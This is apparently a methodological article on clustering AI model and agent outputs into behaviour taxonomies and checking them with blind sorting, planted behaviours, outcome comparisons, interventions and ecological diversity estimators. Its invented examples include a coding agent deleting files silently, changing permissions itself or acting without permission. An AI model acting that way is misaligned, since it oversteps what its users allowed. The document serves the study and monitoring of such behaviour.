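| MASSIVE, intents | 59 | 38 | 56 | 52 | 41 | 62 |
| MASSIVE, domains | 18 | 41 | 60 | 37 | 20 | 20 |
| CLINC150, intents | 150 | 172 | 167 | 142 | 146 | 142 |
| CLINC150, domains | 10 | 163 | 176 | 107 | 39 | 31 |

The silhouette and BIC give nearly the same number of clusters for intents and domains, since neither uses information about which of the two the user wants. The pairwise method gives fewer clusters for domains than for intents in every case. With only 198 questions, GPT-4 came close to the true number of domains in MTOP and MASSIVE.

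The method does much worse on the ten CLINC150 domains, producing 107 clusters with GPT-3.5 and 39 with GPT-4. Both models are now old, but a better one would not solve the problem, because even perfect answers led to 31 clusters. The cause is probably the tree. If it joins texts from different domains before it has finished joining texts from the same domain, no level matches the ten domains, and the method can only choose the least bad one. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method depends on the quality of the clusters.

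One success also looks accidental from the last column. GPT-3.5 found 92 of the 102 MTOP intents, while perfect answers gave 37, so its wrong answers must have moved the count closer to 102. The researchers also took the example pairs from the human labels, which gave the method a hint about the right level.

*Cequel* (2025) uses similar questions to change the clusters themselves. It asks a language model whether two texts belong together, then records a "must-link" between them if the answer is yes and a "cannot-link" if it is no. These answers could correct a bad grouping that choosing another level of the tree would not fix.

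For a taxonomy of behaviour, the example pairs should show the distinctions that matter. For instance, the analyst would mark asking before deleting a file and deleting it silently as different, but a retry in Python and a retry in JavaScript as the same. The analyst should still check the clusters at the chosen level against these pairs. If no level matches all the pairs, the tree probably groups the items by the wrong criterion.

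### Behaviours that cut across the tree

Some behaviours don't fit into a single tree, however finely it is split. Suppose an assistant performs ten kinds of task in six tones, and every combination occurs. Two separate lists, one of tasks and one of tones, describe this with 16 categories. A single tree has to divide by task or by tone first. If it divides by task first, each tone appears in ten places and the lowest level has 60 entries. Someone who wants to know how often the assistant is apologetic then has to add up ten of those entries. If the tree divides by tone first, each task appears in six places.

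Similarly, a tree of subjects splits blind retrying across Python, JavaScript and any other language the agent uses, and no cut groups those cases without including everything else in the branches. Clio prompts Claude to put each cluster in one category even if several would fit. This keeps the totals simple, but a cluster about harassing people online then appears under either harassment or social media, and a reader who opens the other branch won't find it.

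The usual remedy is to build a separate tree for each criterion. Clio extracts several facets from each conversation, including the task, the language and a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is. It builds its clusters from one facet and lets the analyst colour them by another, for instance to see which tasks have the most refusals. Tamkin and colleagues combined task and language in this way and found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss elderly care, a finding that would not fit naturally into a single tree of topics.

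Combining criteria requires more data. Sorting 3,000 outputs into ten tasks gives an average of 300 per task, and sorting them into six tones gives an average of 500 per tone. Sorting by both gives 60 combinations with an average of only 50 outputs each, and the rarer combinations may have too few to support any claim.

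## Testing clusters against evidence outside the embedding

Fit scores, bootstrap samples and significance tests all use the same embeddings, so none of them can show that a coding agent does the same thing in its Python retries as in its JavaScript retries. Showing this requires evidence from outside the embedding, which an analyst can get in four practical ways.

| Test | Procedure | What failure suggests |
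|---|---|---|
| Blind sorting | A reader who can't see the clusters sorts new outputs by the written definitions | The definitions are unclear, or two categories are one |
| Planted behaviours | The analyst runs the pipeline on synthetic outputs with known behaviours | The pipeline can't detect the distinction, so not finding it in real data means little |
| Outcomes and causes | The analyst compares what the outputs in each cluster lead to, or what produces them | Nothing yet supports treating the two clusters differently |
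| Response to a fix | The analyst changes a prompt, tool or model to remove one behaviour and watches the other | If both disappear, they probably share a cause |

Two clusters can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, people can easily tell Python retries from JavaScript retries, but a single instruction to change something before re-running a failed command would probably reduce both. An engineer who wants a list of things to fix would care more that the two share a fix than that they are easy to tell apart.

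### Sorting new outputs by their definitions

Shuffling the members of two clusters and sorting them again checks a single merge or split, but blind sorting can also check a whole taxonomy. The analyst sets some outputs aside before clustering, and the pipeline assigns them to clusters once the taxonomy is finished. A reader who has seen neither the clusters nor the assignments then sorts the same outputs by the written definitions, with "none" as an option.

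A confusion matrix counts how often the reader makes each choice for items from each cluster. In this invented example, the reader sorts new steps from a coding agent's logs, 50 from each of four clusters.

| Pipeline's cluster | Reader: re-runs failing tests | Reader: repeats failed builds | Reader: asks about permissions | Reader: changes permissions itself | Reader: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
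| Re-runs failing tests | 24 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Repeats failed builds | 21 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Asks about permissions | 0 | 0 | 46 | 2 | 2 |
| Changes permissions itself | 1 | 0 | 3 | 44 | 2 |

The reader agreed with the pipeline on 139 of the 200 steps, or 70%, and most of the disagreement was between the two retry categories. The reader assigned 92 steps from the retry clusters to one of these categories, but only 49 to the matching one, about as many as expected by chance. For the two permission clusters, 90 of 95 matched. Merging the retry categories would raise overall agreement to 91%.

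Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It is 0.07 for the retry pair and 0.89 for the permission pair.

A low value may be the fault of the definitions. Löwe and Silcock's requests about traffic and requests about directions looked like one category until an agent rewrote both definitions. The analyst should therefore rewrite the definitions, repeat the test on outputs that nobody has used yet, and merge the categories if the reader still can't separate them. If most errors go in one direction, for example when the reader puts builds under tests but not tests under builds, one definition probably includes the other. Many answers of "none" suggest that a definition is too narrow or a cluster is mixed.

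Categories can also pass too easily when the subject matter alone reveals which category an example belongs to. Dar guarded against this when searching for mistakes that agents make while checking code. He masked file paths, file names and programming languages before a decision model looked for mistakes, and told the system never to build categories from the language, the repository or the type of vulnerability. One of the four resulting families of mistakes is repeating a call unchanged after it has failed or already returned an answer, so this mistake has a single entry instead of one for each language.

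### Who should do the sorting

A language model can sort far more outputs than a person can, but the model that wrote the cluster labels is poorly suited to checking them. If it misclassified a cautious reply as a refusal when it named a cluster, it will probably make the same mistake on similar replies when it checks the name, so high agreement would show only that the model is consistent. A different model is a better choice, but models trained on similar text can share mistakes, so the analyst should also compare a sample of its classifications with people's.

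*FailureScope* describes a check of its cluster labels by a second, closely related model. GPT-5.4 labelled the clusters, and GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller model from the same company, labelled them again with the same prompt and examples. The check used an earlier version of the taxonomy with 15 clusters. The models chose the same type of failure for 11 of the 15, but kappa was only 0.25. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 64% of the clusters. In all four disagreements, GPT-5.4 chose faulty reasoning and the smaller model chose missing knowledge.

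GPT-5.4-nano also judged whether ten tasks from each cluster matched the cluster's label. Only 54.7% did. The share was 93.3% for clusters about arithmetic and 30.0% for the parts of the largest cluster. Either many labels were poor or many clusters were mixed, and *FailureScope* reports no such check for the final 25 clusters. The check also could not have found duplicate clusters, because the model was given only one label per task and a task can match two labels equally well.

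Sun and colleagues describe four stages at which a conversation between two models goes wrong, and they had four experts label 100 conversations for these stages. Half the conversations were failures, and the experts did not know which models took part, how they scored or what the automated judge had decided. (One appendix mentions three annotators, but the main text and the detailed account give four.) The experts' agreement, measured by a multi-rater kappa, ranged from 0.40 on whether every claim had a source to 0.69 on whether the partners combined their information. The automated judge agreed with the experts' majority at 0.51 to 0.73, so it was a reasonable substitute for them.

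The experts answered a separate yes-or-no question for each stage. Their agreement shows that people can recognise each failure, but it doesn't show that any two are distinct. The experts never sorted anything into the original sixteen clusters, so their answers support the count of four better than the count of sixteen.

### Planting known behaviours

Blind sorting depends on the outputs and definitions the analyst already has, so it can't reveal a behaviour that the pipeline missed. For that, an analyst can create outputs with known behaviours and see which ones the pipeline finds. Suppose an analyst writes 400 agent steps, 100 for each combination of two subjects (databases and web pages) and two behaviours (asking the user and acting without permission). The pipeline might return any of these results:

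| Clusters returned | Recovers the subjects | Recovers the behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Two, one for each subject | yes | no |
| Two, one for each behaviour | no | yes |
| Four, one for each combination | yes | yes, but lists each behaviour twice |

If the pipeline returns the two subjects as its clusters, the analyst learns that it cannot detect asking, at least in texts like these. The behaviours still differ, and a real log may contain both even if the pipeline reports neither.

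Tamkin and colleagues ran this kind of test on Clio, using synthetic chats generated from known categories. Clio was 94% accurate overall, and similarly accurate across languages. The score measures only whether Clio's low-level clusters ended up in the right broad category, although the researchers also generated the chats from narrower categories.

This is weak evidence about granularity. In the invented example, scoring by subject would give full marks to both the pipeline that returned two subject clusters and the one that returned four clusters. Similarly, if Clio had split every planted narrow category into three, each piece could still have gone to the right broad category. If it had merged two narrow categories from the same broad one, the score could also have stayed the same. Only clusters that mix broad categories necessarily lower the score. The result is good evidence that Clio's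 broad totals can be trusted on data of this kind, but Clio could have got the same score with many different numbers of base clusters.

A single accuracy figure can also hide a behaviour that the pipeline missed entirely. An error rate of 6% across the 19,476 chats is about 1,170 errors, which could include every example of a behaviour that appears in 1% of them, or about 195 chats. An analyst worried about rare misconduct should report recovery for each planted behaviour separately, and repeat the test with fewer and fewer examples to find the smallest number that still produces a cluster.

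The final taxonomy is straightforward to score if the planted set includes hard pairs. Some pairs should show the same behaviour on different subjects, to test whether the taxonomy groups them together. Others should show different behaviours in nearly the same words, to test whether it separates them. Clio's planted categories were conversation topics, which embeddings capture well, so its 94% result may not carry over to a taxonomy of model behaviour.

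Synthetic outputs also tend to be easier to cluster than real ones. A model asked to write an example of "acts without permission" may well mention permission in every example, whereas a real agent just runs the command. One way to avoid this is to take real agent steps and change only the part that shows the behaviour. Even then, passing the test only shows what the pipeline can find, so the clusters it returns for real data still need their own checks.

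### Comparing outcomes

If two clusters lead to different results, they are worth keeping separate for anyone who cares about those results. Dar tested this with four agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each agent reviewed the same 2,737 warnings from programs that scan code for security flaws, and had to decide which warnings pointed to real flaws. According to the benchmark's labels, 89% of the warnings were false alarms. The agents produced 10,515 runs, with 87,140 steps in total.

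Dar sorted these steps into two trees. For the first, Dar used text patterns to divide them into 29 behaviours, according to the tool the agent used, what it said it was doing, what it was looking at and how it justified its verdict. For the second, Dar also split the steps by tool first, but then ran k-means on the embeddings. This gave 36 leaves that divide the steps by what the code is about, such as database queries or redirects.

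The agents' accuracy varied widely by subject, from 0.24 to 0.88 across the eight subjects that Dar reports. All four agents got only about a quarter of the verdicts right on flaws in front-end web code and on network security. They were right almost every time when they identified code as third-party or not used in production.

Dar checked whether a few unusual warnings could explain this gap. Each subject covered between 134 and 209 commits (saved changes to a code repository), and removing the three largest commits changed accuracy by at most 0.02. Real flaws made up 5–18% of the warnings in every subject, too small a range to explain the gap. He had also excluded one repository that supplied 265 of the 574 warnings all four agents judged wrongly. The benchmark labelled 5% of that repository's warnings as real, while the agents called 58% of them vulnerabilities, and the code they cited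 does look exploitable.

Dar suggests the labels there may be wrong, or that the benchmark counts reports of flaws that existed before the commit as false alarms. The second explanation could affect other repositories too. Some of the low accuracy on front-end code, where the agents answered "vulnerable" 88% of the time, might then be due more to the benchmark's labels than to the agents' mistakes.

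If the labels are broadly sound, the division by subject is useful because a security team can use it to decide which verdicts to distrust. Dar also had a decision model read 1,546 "vulnerable" verdicts and judge whether the agent had shown how an attacker's input could reach the code. Verdicts that passed this test were right 18% of the time, and the others 9%. The test applies to every subject, so a team could reasonably sort the same verdicts by subject, by quality of argument, or by both.

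The outcomes also don't support keeping all eight subjects as separate entries. Two subjects have accuracies of 0.24 and 0.27, based on 778 and 743 runs, a difference small enough to be chance. Two others are tied at 0.45. The subjects in each pair may still differ in why the agents go wrong, but accuracy alone gives no reason to separate them.

The 29 behaviours were much less informative about why agents disagreed. Dar gave each run a profile of how often each behaviour occurred, and compared the profiles by cosine similarity. When two agents reached opposite verdicts on the same warning, their profiles were only 0.022 less similar than when they agreed. On one warning, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, but one reported a vulnerability and the other a false alarm. They differed in how they judged the evidence, which a taxonomy of investigative steps mostly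 leaves out.

The profiles also depended heavily on the task. The profiles of two models working on the same warning had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.29 for one model working on two different warnings. An analyst who compares behaviours between sets of tasks may therefore be measuring differences between the tasks.

### When the clusters already contain the outcome

In *FailureScope*, each task's embedding consists mostly of pass/fail results from 18 models, so the clusters are almost certain to differ in which models fail. That difference can't count as independent evidence for the clusters.

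The clusters need support from outside the embedding because the other evidence for the number 25 is weak. Six ways of weighting the pass-or-fail pattern against the wording gave between 8 and 25 clusters. According to the paper, the silhouette score decided the weighting, but the chosen version scored 0.119, lower than three of the five alternatives (0.15, 0.21 and 0.28). A rerun of the chosen version gave 23 clusters.

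To test whether the taxonomy helps diagnose a new model, *FailureScope* leaves out one model at a time and rebuilds the clusters from the other 17. It then ranks the clusters by how badly the left-out model does on them, using a small sample of that model's results. Kendall's tau compares this ranking with the one from the full results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With 50 tasks spread over the clusters, tau was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks and 0.64 for 50 tasks spread over the original benchmarks.

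Leaving the model out prevents its results from shaping the clusters. However, the test still scores every method on how well it ranks the taxonomy's own clusters, which favours a sample that covers those clusters. If the goal were to rank the six benchmarks, a sample spread over the benchmarks would probably score best. A fairer comparison would use a list of weaknesses that somebody else had drawn up. The taxonomy's advantage also varies with sample size. With 10 tasks, the taxonomy scored 0.33 and no other method scored above 0.03. With 25, the taxonomy still scored 0.33, but random sampling scored 0.31. With 100, spreading tasks over the benchmarks did slightly better than the taxonomy, at 0.76 against 0.74.

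Another result depends less on sampling. *FailureScope* predicted the clusters in which each missing model would fail at least half the tasks, using the record of the most similar other model. The predictions had an AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. Similar models evidently tend to fail in the same clusters, but the predictions might be just as accurate with 10 clusters or 50.

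Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed 89–100% of the tasks in clusters labelled with astronomy, anatomy, abstract algebra, business ethics and business governance. Llama-3 70B, an older open model, failed only 7% of the business governance tasks. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be that much worse at the subject. A fault in the project's own scoring is a more likely explanation, because the project tested the recent models itself but took the older open models' results from a public leaderboard.

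If so, the five clusters would share one cause, and correcting the scoring would remove most of the failures in all of them. *FailureScope* suggests that the test software caused a similar problem in a separate collection of longer conversations, where GPT-5.4 failed 99% of the tasks in one cluster and no other model failed any. An analyst who finds a cluster with a surprising outcome should read the raw answers before treating it as a behaviour.

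### Coherent clusters that are hard to predict

If a user's message reliably triggers a behaviour, the behaviour should be predictable from the message. *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery*, a forum post about a short exploratory project, tried this on 100,000 chat transcripts from Google's Gemini. The researchers split each transcript into the user's messages, Gemini's thoughts and Gemini's replies. A language model then listed 10 to 20 notable features of each part without seeing the others. The researchers embedded and clustered these features, then had a model name each cluster from 100 random members.

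The researchers mostly failed to predict the 1,000 most common clusters of Gemini's thoughts and replies from the features of the user's messages. They measured success by F1, which is high only if the predictions cover most of the real cases and include few false alarms. Many of the clusters still look coherent. In some, Gemini considers whether a scenario is real or a role-play, keeps track of how much text it can still produce, or gets stuck in a loop.

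The best predictions were mostly obvious ones. Replies in Portuguese had an F1 of 0.85, and the strongest clue was Portuguese in the user's messages. Replies about HTTP status codes had an F1 of 0.89. Among clusters of thoughts, the fifth-highest F1 was only 0.53.

A cluster can be meaningful even if it is predicted poorly, because the behaviour may come from the model's training or from chance. The feature lists also add noise, since the model that wrote them picked out interesting features and might mention a loop in one transcript but omit it in the next, which no predictor could anticipate. F1 also penalises errors on rare clusters heavily, because a few false alarms among 100,000 transcripts can outnumber the real cases.

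Good prediction wouldn't show that a cluster is distinct either. Two clusters that hold the same behaviour should both be easy to predict from the same clues. The two strongest clues for a Portuguese reply were clusters of user features called "Portuguese Language Phrases and Quotes" and "Portuguese Language and Content", which could easily be near-duplicates. To test distinctness, the researchers would have to compare two clusters directly and check whether different messages trigger them. For instance, loops that follow long calculations and loops that follow role-play might need separate investigation, even if neither cluster is very predictable.

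### Sixteen mechanisms or sixteen tasks

Sun and colleagues focus on why two copies of a model, each given half the information, do worse than one copy with all of it. They measured this gap, which they call the collaboration tax, and used the sixteen clusters to explain it. They argue that further splits would only divide a single type of task without revealing new mechanisms.

The study's rule for choosing k is to take the smallest number at which one task family dominates every cluster. This seems better suited to finding tasks than mechanisms. The study used 32 tasks in three families, and each of the sixteen clusters has a different most common task. If each cluster's most common task were drawn independently at random from the 32, the chance of sixteen different ones would be about 1%. That figure is only a rough guide, since a cluster that contains most of one task's failures leaves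 fewer for the others. Still, we would expect this pattern if the clusters follow the tasks' vocabulary, which TF-IDF encourages.

Several cluster names suggest that the clusters may reflect tasks rather than mechanisms. "failed_to_verify_triangle_existence" comes mainly from a task about counting triangles, and "assumed_incorrect_word_fit" from crosswords. Both could describe a model that accepts a claim without checking it. Sun and colleagues distinguish them, putting the first under rechecking the answer and the second under making claims, but the clustering can't show whether the difference lies in the mechanism or in the puzzle. The most common task may also account for only part of a cluster, in which case the cluster could hold a mechanism that several tasks share.

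Replacing sixteen clusters with four stages removes the puzzles' vocabulary, but the four stages overlap a good deal. In 67% of failed conversations, at least two stages went wrong. Failure to combine information never occurred alone. Of the failed conversations that lacked combining, rechecking or both, about two-thirds lacked both, and rechecking barely improved predictions of the gap after accounting for combining. Combining and rechecking could therefore be one behaviour that the researchers described twice.

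### Applying a fix

An intervention can separate behaviours that nearly always occur together. In one of Dar's practical cases, an expired access token caused authentication failures across many unrelated runs. Clustering by task might have put those failures under a dozen headings, but a new token should end them all. If it had ended only half of them, the rest would need another explanation and probably another entry in the taxonomy.

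Sun and colleagues wrote one instruction for each stage, telling the models to base their claims on stated facts, ask their partner for missing information, write out the combined picture, and recompute the answer before accepting it. They then tested prompts with all four instructions and prompts with one left out at a time. The table gives the percentage of the collaboration tax that each version removed.

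| Instructions in the prompt | Spatial puzzles | Relational queries | Constraint problems | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 27.1 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 38.3 |
| All except sourced claims | 37.3 | −2.4 | 45.6 | 27.7 |
| All except asking | 12.1 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 18.4 |
| All except combining | 30.3 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 36.3 |
| All except rechecking | 2.3 | 2.8 | 29.4 | 9.9 |

On spatial puzzles, leaving out the instruction to recheck removed nearly all the benefit (2.3 ± 12.5), while leaving out the instruction to combine information made no clear difference (30.3 ± 9.9). The 95% intervals don't overlap. Telling the models to combine information didn't make up for a missing recheck, which is good evidence that the two aren't interchangeable. The observational data had shown no such difference.

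The evidence is weaker in the other direction. The prompt worked about as well without the instruction to combine, perhaps because a model that recomputes the answer has to combine the information anyway. If so, one instruction repairs both failures, and a list of fixes might need only one entry for them.

Sun and colleagues also conclude that a different stage is the main obstacle in each family: rechecking for spatial puzzles, sourced claims for relational queries, and asking for constraint problems. The table gives only limited support for this. Leaving out rechecking hurt performance on relational queries almost as much as leaving out sourced claims did, and on constraint problems almost as much as leaving out asking did. The intervals for the relational queries are also wide, at 21 to 38 points either side. The simpler idea that rechecking matters in all three families fits the results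 about as well.

A more direct test would add each instruction alone, then count every type of failure. The table shows only changes in the overall score, so an instruction could have reduced the failure it targeted while another failure kept the score low. Sun and colleagues already had an automated judge that could label all four stages, so they could have checked whether telling models to recompute their answers also made them combine their information more often.

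## Stating the count and comparing it between models

Suppose a report on a coding agent says: "We found 42 distinct failure modes." Readers can't tell from this what the analysts counted or how they grouped it, and running a clustering algorithm doesn't justify the word "distinct". A better account of the same invented study might read:

> We drew 6,000 failed steps from 900 runs and grouped them by what the agent did, regardless of programming language. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 15 returned 42 clusters. After reading members of every cluster, we made nine merges and two splits, which left 35 categories. These cover 81% of the steps, and the rest remain unassigned. Minimum sizes from 10 to 40 gave between 67 and 24 clusters before merging. In 100 bootstrap samples of whole runs, 31 of the 42 clusters had an average Jaccard overlap of at least 0.75.

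An abstract has no room for all of this, but it can still include "35 categories, at the level of detail we chose, cover 81% of the failed steps".

| What to report | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | whether forty retries in one run count once or forty times |
| Grouping criterion | whether the entries are behaviours, subjects or tasks |
| Sample size, in outputs and in runs or conversations | how rare a behaviour could be and still appear |
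| Settings tried, including rejected ones | how much choice the analysts had |
| Range of counts | how much the number depends on that choice |
| Stability of each cluster | which entries another sample would probably return |
| Merges and splits | how far the final list differs from the algorithm's output |
| Share unassigned | how much of the data the list describes |

The scribe study published most of this, including its full range of 17 to 54 clusters. Microbiologists have a similar rule for counting the kinds of microbe in a sample from its DNA. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* recommends naming the software that cleaned the data, because the count depends on which software was used.

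### Why larger samples contain more clusters

If a behaviour makes up 0.1% of an agent's steps, a random sample of 100 steps has about a 10% chance of including it. The chance is 63% for 1,000 steps and over 99% for 5,000. A collection with many rare behaviours will keep yielding new ones as the sample grows. With HDBSCAN and a minimum cluster size of 15, the sample would typically need about 15,000 steps to include enough examples of the 0.1% behaviour to form a cluster. K-means with a fixed k doesn't show this growth because it puts new behaviours into existing clusters.

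Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, explain that most species are rare, so the number observed is too low and rises with the number of animals caught. One remedy is rarefaction, which reduces the larger sample to the size of the smaller one. If a sample of n outputs has x outputs in some category, the chance that a random subsample of m outputs includes the category is

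1 − C(n − x, m) / C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up this chance over all the categories gives the number we would expect to find in m outputs. Analysts can also draw many subsamples and average the counts.

Rarefaction can reverse a ranking. *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) reanalysed another ecologist's beetle catches from two forest sites.

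| Comparison | Second-growth forest | Old-growth forest |
|---|---|---|
| All beetles caught | 140 species among 976 beetles | 112 species among 237 beetles |
| Equal samples of 237 beetles | 70 species | 112 species |
| Equal coverage of 65% | 31 species | 112 species |

Coverage, in the last row, is the share of all the beetles at a site that belong to species already in the sample. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate it:

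coverage = 1 − f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of species caught exactly once. If the next beetle belonged to a new species, that species would have one member in the enlarged sample. The chance of this is therefore about the same as the share of the sample that consists of such single catches. In the old-growth forest, 84 of 237 beetles were the only one of their species, so coverage was about 65%. In the second-growth forest, 70 of 976 were, so it was about 93%.

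Equal sample sizes still understate the difference between the sites. The species found in a sample of 237 beetles cover 85% of the beetles in the second-growth forest but only 65% in the old-growth forest, where many more species are missing from the sample. Chao and Jost therefore prefer to compare samples with equal coverage. If one site had twice as many species as another, with the same pattern of common and rare ones, samples with equal coverage would give a ratio of two, while samples of equal size would usually give a lower ratio.

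The same reversal could happen with two models. An analyst with four times as many outputs from an old model as from a new one might list more behaviours for the old model, even if the new one is more varied. Comparing samples of equal size is the simplest correction, and comparing samples of equal coverage is a useful second check.

### Estimating how many clusters the sample missed

Suppose an analyst sorts 1,000 outputs into 40 clusters, of which 12 have one member and 6 have two. Coverage is 1 − 12/1,000 = 98.8%, so about 1.2% of the model's outputs belong to clusters that the sample missed. The analyst can't tell from coverage alone how many clusters make up that 1.2%.

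The Chao1 estimator, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced in 1984, uses the rarest clusters to estimate the number missed:

estimated total = clusters observed + f₁² / (2f₂),

where f₂ is the number of clusters seen exactly twice. Here the estimate is 40 + 144/12 = 52.

The formula follows from assuming that all the rare clusters are equally common and that each is expected to appear λ times in a sample of this size. The numbers of clusters seen zero, one and two times are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, so the number missed is f₁²/(2f₂). In the example, λ is 1 and 12 clusters are missing. If some clusters are much rarer than others, more will be missing than the formula gives, so the estimate of 52 is a minimum. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to music, notes that this makes the share of categories found a maximum. In the example, the analyst has found at most 40/52,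 or 77%, of the clusters, although those clusters account for nearly 99% of the outputs.

Near-duplicate clusters can distort the estimate badly. Suppose that six of the 12 clusters with one member are oddly worded cases of behaviours that already have large clusters. Merging these six into the large clusters leaves 34 clusters, with six seen once and six seen twice, and lowers the estimate by 15, to 34 + 36/12 = 37.

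Errors in reading DNA cause a similar problem for microbiologists, because a misread sequence can look like a new species that occurs once. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, estimate the true number of species seen once from the numbers seen two, three and four times. For a large sample, a rough minimum is 2f₂²/(3f₃), where f₂ and f₃ are the numbers of species seen twice and three times. If four of the 40 clusters had three members, the minimum would be 2 × 36/12 = 6 true single-member clusters. These counts are too small to show that the other six single-member clusters are false, but the estimate is a good reason to read all 12.

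Removing small clusters causes the opposite error. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, point out that Chao1 is meaningless for data from software that deletes sequences seen only once. HDBSCAN with a minimum size of 15 never returns a cluster with one member, so Chao1 would add nothing to the observed count and Good–Turing coverage would be 100%, however many behaviours the sample missed. The same happens if an analyst drops small clusters for privacy. The formulas need a method that allows single-member clusters, such as agglomerative clustering with a distance threshold.

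Model outputs may break other assumptions behind these estimates:

- **The draws are random and independent.** Forty retries in one agent run are not. Ecologists who use traps or plots often count how many of them contain each species instead of counting individuals. An analyst can similarly count the clusters that appear in exactly one run and in exactly two. Forty retries from a single run then count as one sighting, which correctly marks the behaviour as rarely seen.
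- **The source stays the same.** A count from coding tasks can't estimate what the model would do in medical conversations, and a new model version or system prompt may change the behaviours and their frequencies.
- **The categories exist before the count.** A beetle's species doesn't depend on which other beetles the ecologist catches, but reclustering a larger sample can move the boundaries of every cluster. The analyst should fix the rule for what counts as the same behaviour before estimating how many remain unseen.

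Even when the assumptions hold, long extrapolations are unreliable. Chao and colleagues say predictions of the number of species are reliable only up to about double or triple the original sample size. An analyst with 1,000 outputs could reasonably predict the number of clusters in 2,000 but not in a million.

Researchers have started to use these estimates for language models. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many different meanings a model could produce in reply to one question, since a model that gives many different answers is more likely to be wrong. Studies of this kind often draw only ten replies. A simple assumption is that the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is one-third as likely as the first, and so on. Under that assumption, ten replies will on average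 miss at least one meaning if there are more than four.

McCabe and colleagues consider an estimate that divides the number of meanings observed by the Good–Turing coverage. If ten replies contain five meanings and three of these appear once, coverage is 70% and the estimate is 5/0.7, or about 7. When all ten replies differ, coverage is zero and the estimate is undefined, so they switch to one calculated from the similarities between replies. They also used their estimates to correct a measure of how varied the replies are. On biomedical questions, this cut the average squared error for the model Gemma-3 from 1.79 to 0.69. They measured these errors against an estimate from 100 replies, because the true variety is unknown.

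Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, apply Chao1 to short pieces of prompt that change a model's behaviour, such as "no filler words". They collect these pieces from the web, from a language model's suggestions and from prompts optimised by another program, and use the overlap to estimate how many remain unfound. They acknowledge that each source supplies its pieces as a batch, so the draws aren't fully independent, and that the estimate covers only what these sources could eventually supply. They match pieces from different runs by word overlap, and a stricter matching rule would leave more pieces that appear only once, which would usually raise the estimate.

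### Effective numbers

A plain count gives a behaviour that appears once the same weight as one that appears in half the outputs. Suppose five clusters hold 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of a model's outputs. The count is five, but most outputs belong to one cluster. An effective number is the number of equally common clusters that would be just as varied. Ecologists use a family of these called Hill numbers:

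D = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … )^(1/(1 − q)),

where the p's are the clusters' shares. The order, q, sets how much weight common clusters receive. At order 0, the Hill number is the plain count. The formula has no value at order 1, but as q approaches 1 it approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable the next output's cluster is. At order 2, it is 1 divided by the chance that two random outputs belong to the same cluster. In the example, that chance is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.415, so the effective number is 2.41.

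*Entropy and Diversity* (2020) calls q a "viewpoint parameter" because it reflects how much importance someone attaches to rare species. Chao and colleagues advise reporting at least orders q = 0, 1 and 2. Higher orders depend less on rare clusters, which makes them less sensitive to sample size but also means that a safety reviewer looking for rare misconduct can't rely on order 2.

Higher orders don't protect against duplicates, however. Suppose the algorithm splits the largest cluster into three equal parts that hold the same behaviour.

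| Measure | Original five clusters | After splitting the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 (plain count) | 5 | 7 |
| Order 1 | 3.18 | 6.16 |
| Order 2 | 2.41 | 5.71 |
| Order 2, with duplicates treated as identical | 2.41 | 2.41 |

The split raises the plain count by 40% but more than doubles the effective number at order 2. Splitting one of the smallest clusters in half would leave the effective number at order 2 almost unchanged, at 2.42. Duplicates of large clusters therefore distort effective numbers the most, while Chao1 is most sensitive to duplicates that appear only once.

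The last row of the table uses a measure that Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed in 2012, which takes account of how similar the clusters are. The analyst gives each pair of clusters a similarity z between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). At order 2, the effective number becomes 1 divided by the average similarity of two random outputs, or

1 / (sum of pᵢ × zᵢⱼ × pⱼ over all pairs i and j, including each cluster with itself).

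If every pair of different clusters has a similarity of 0, this measure equals the ordinary Hill number. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies it to places in AI-generated images, so that places that are nearly alike add less to a model's diversity score than distinct ones.

The Vendi Score estimates the effective number of dissimilar items in a sample without using clusters (*The Vendi Score*, 2022). The analyst builds a table of the similarity between every two outputs, divides it by the number of outputs, and finds its eigenvalues, which show how the variety is spread over independent directions. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so the analyst can treat them as shares and calculate the Hill number of order 1. For example, if four outputs form two pairs, identical within each pair and completely dissimilar between pairs, the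 eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the score is 2. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to other orders. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the computation generally grows with the cube of the number of outputs, so ten times as many outputs take about a thousand times as much computation.

Both methods still require the analyst to choose a resolution, through the similarity measure. If the three duplicates above had a similarity of 0.9 instead of 1, the effective number would be 2.56, and at 0.5 it would be 3.39. Giving the Python retries and the JavaScript retries a similarity of 0.5 is much the same kind of decision as choosing whether to merge them.

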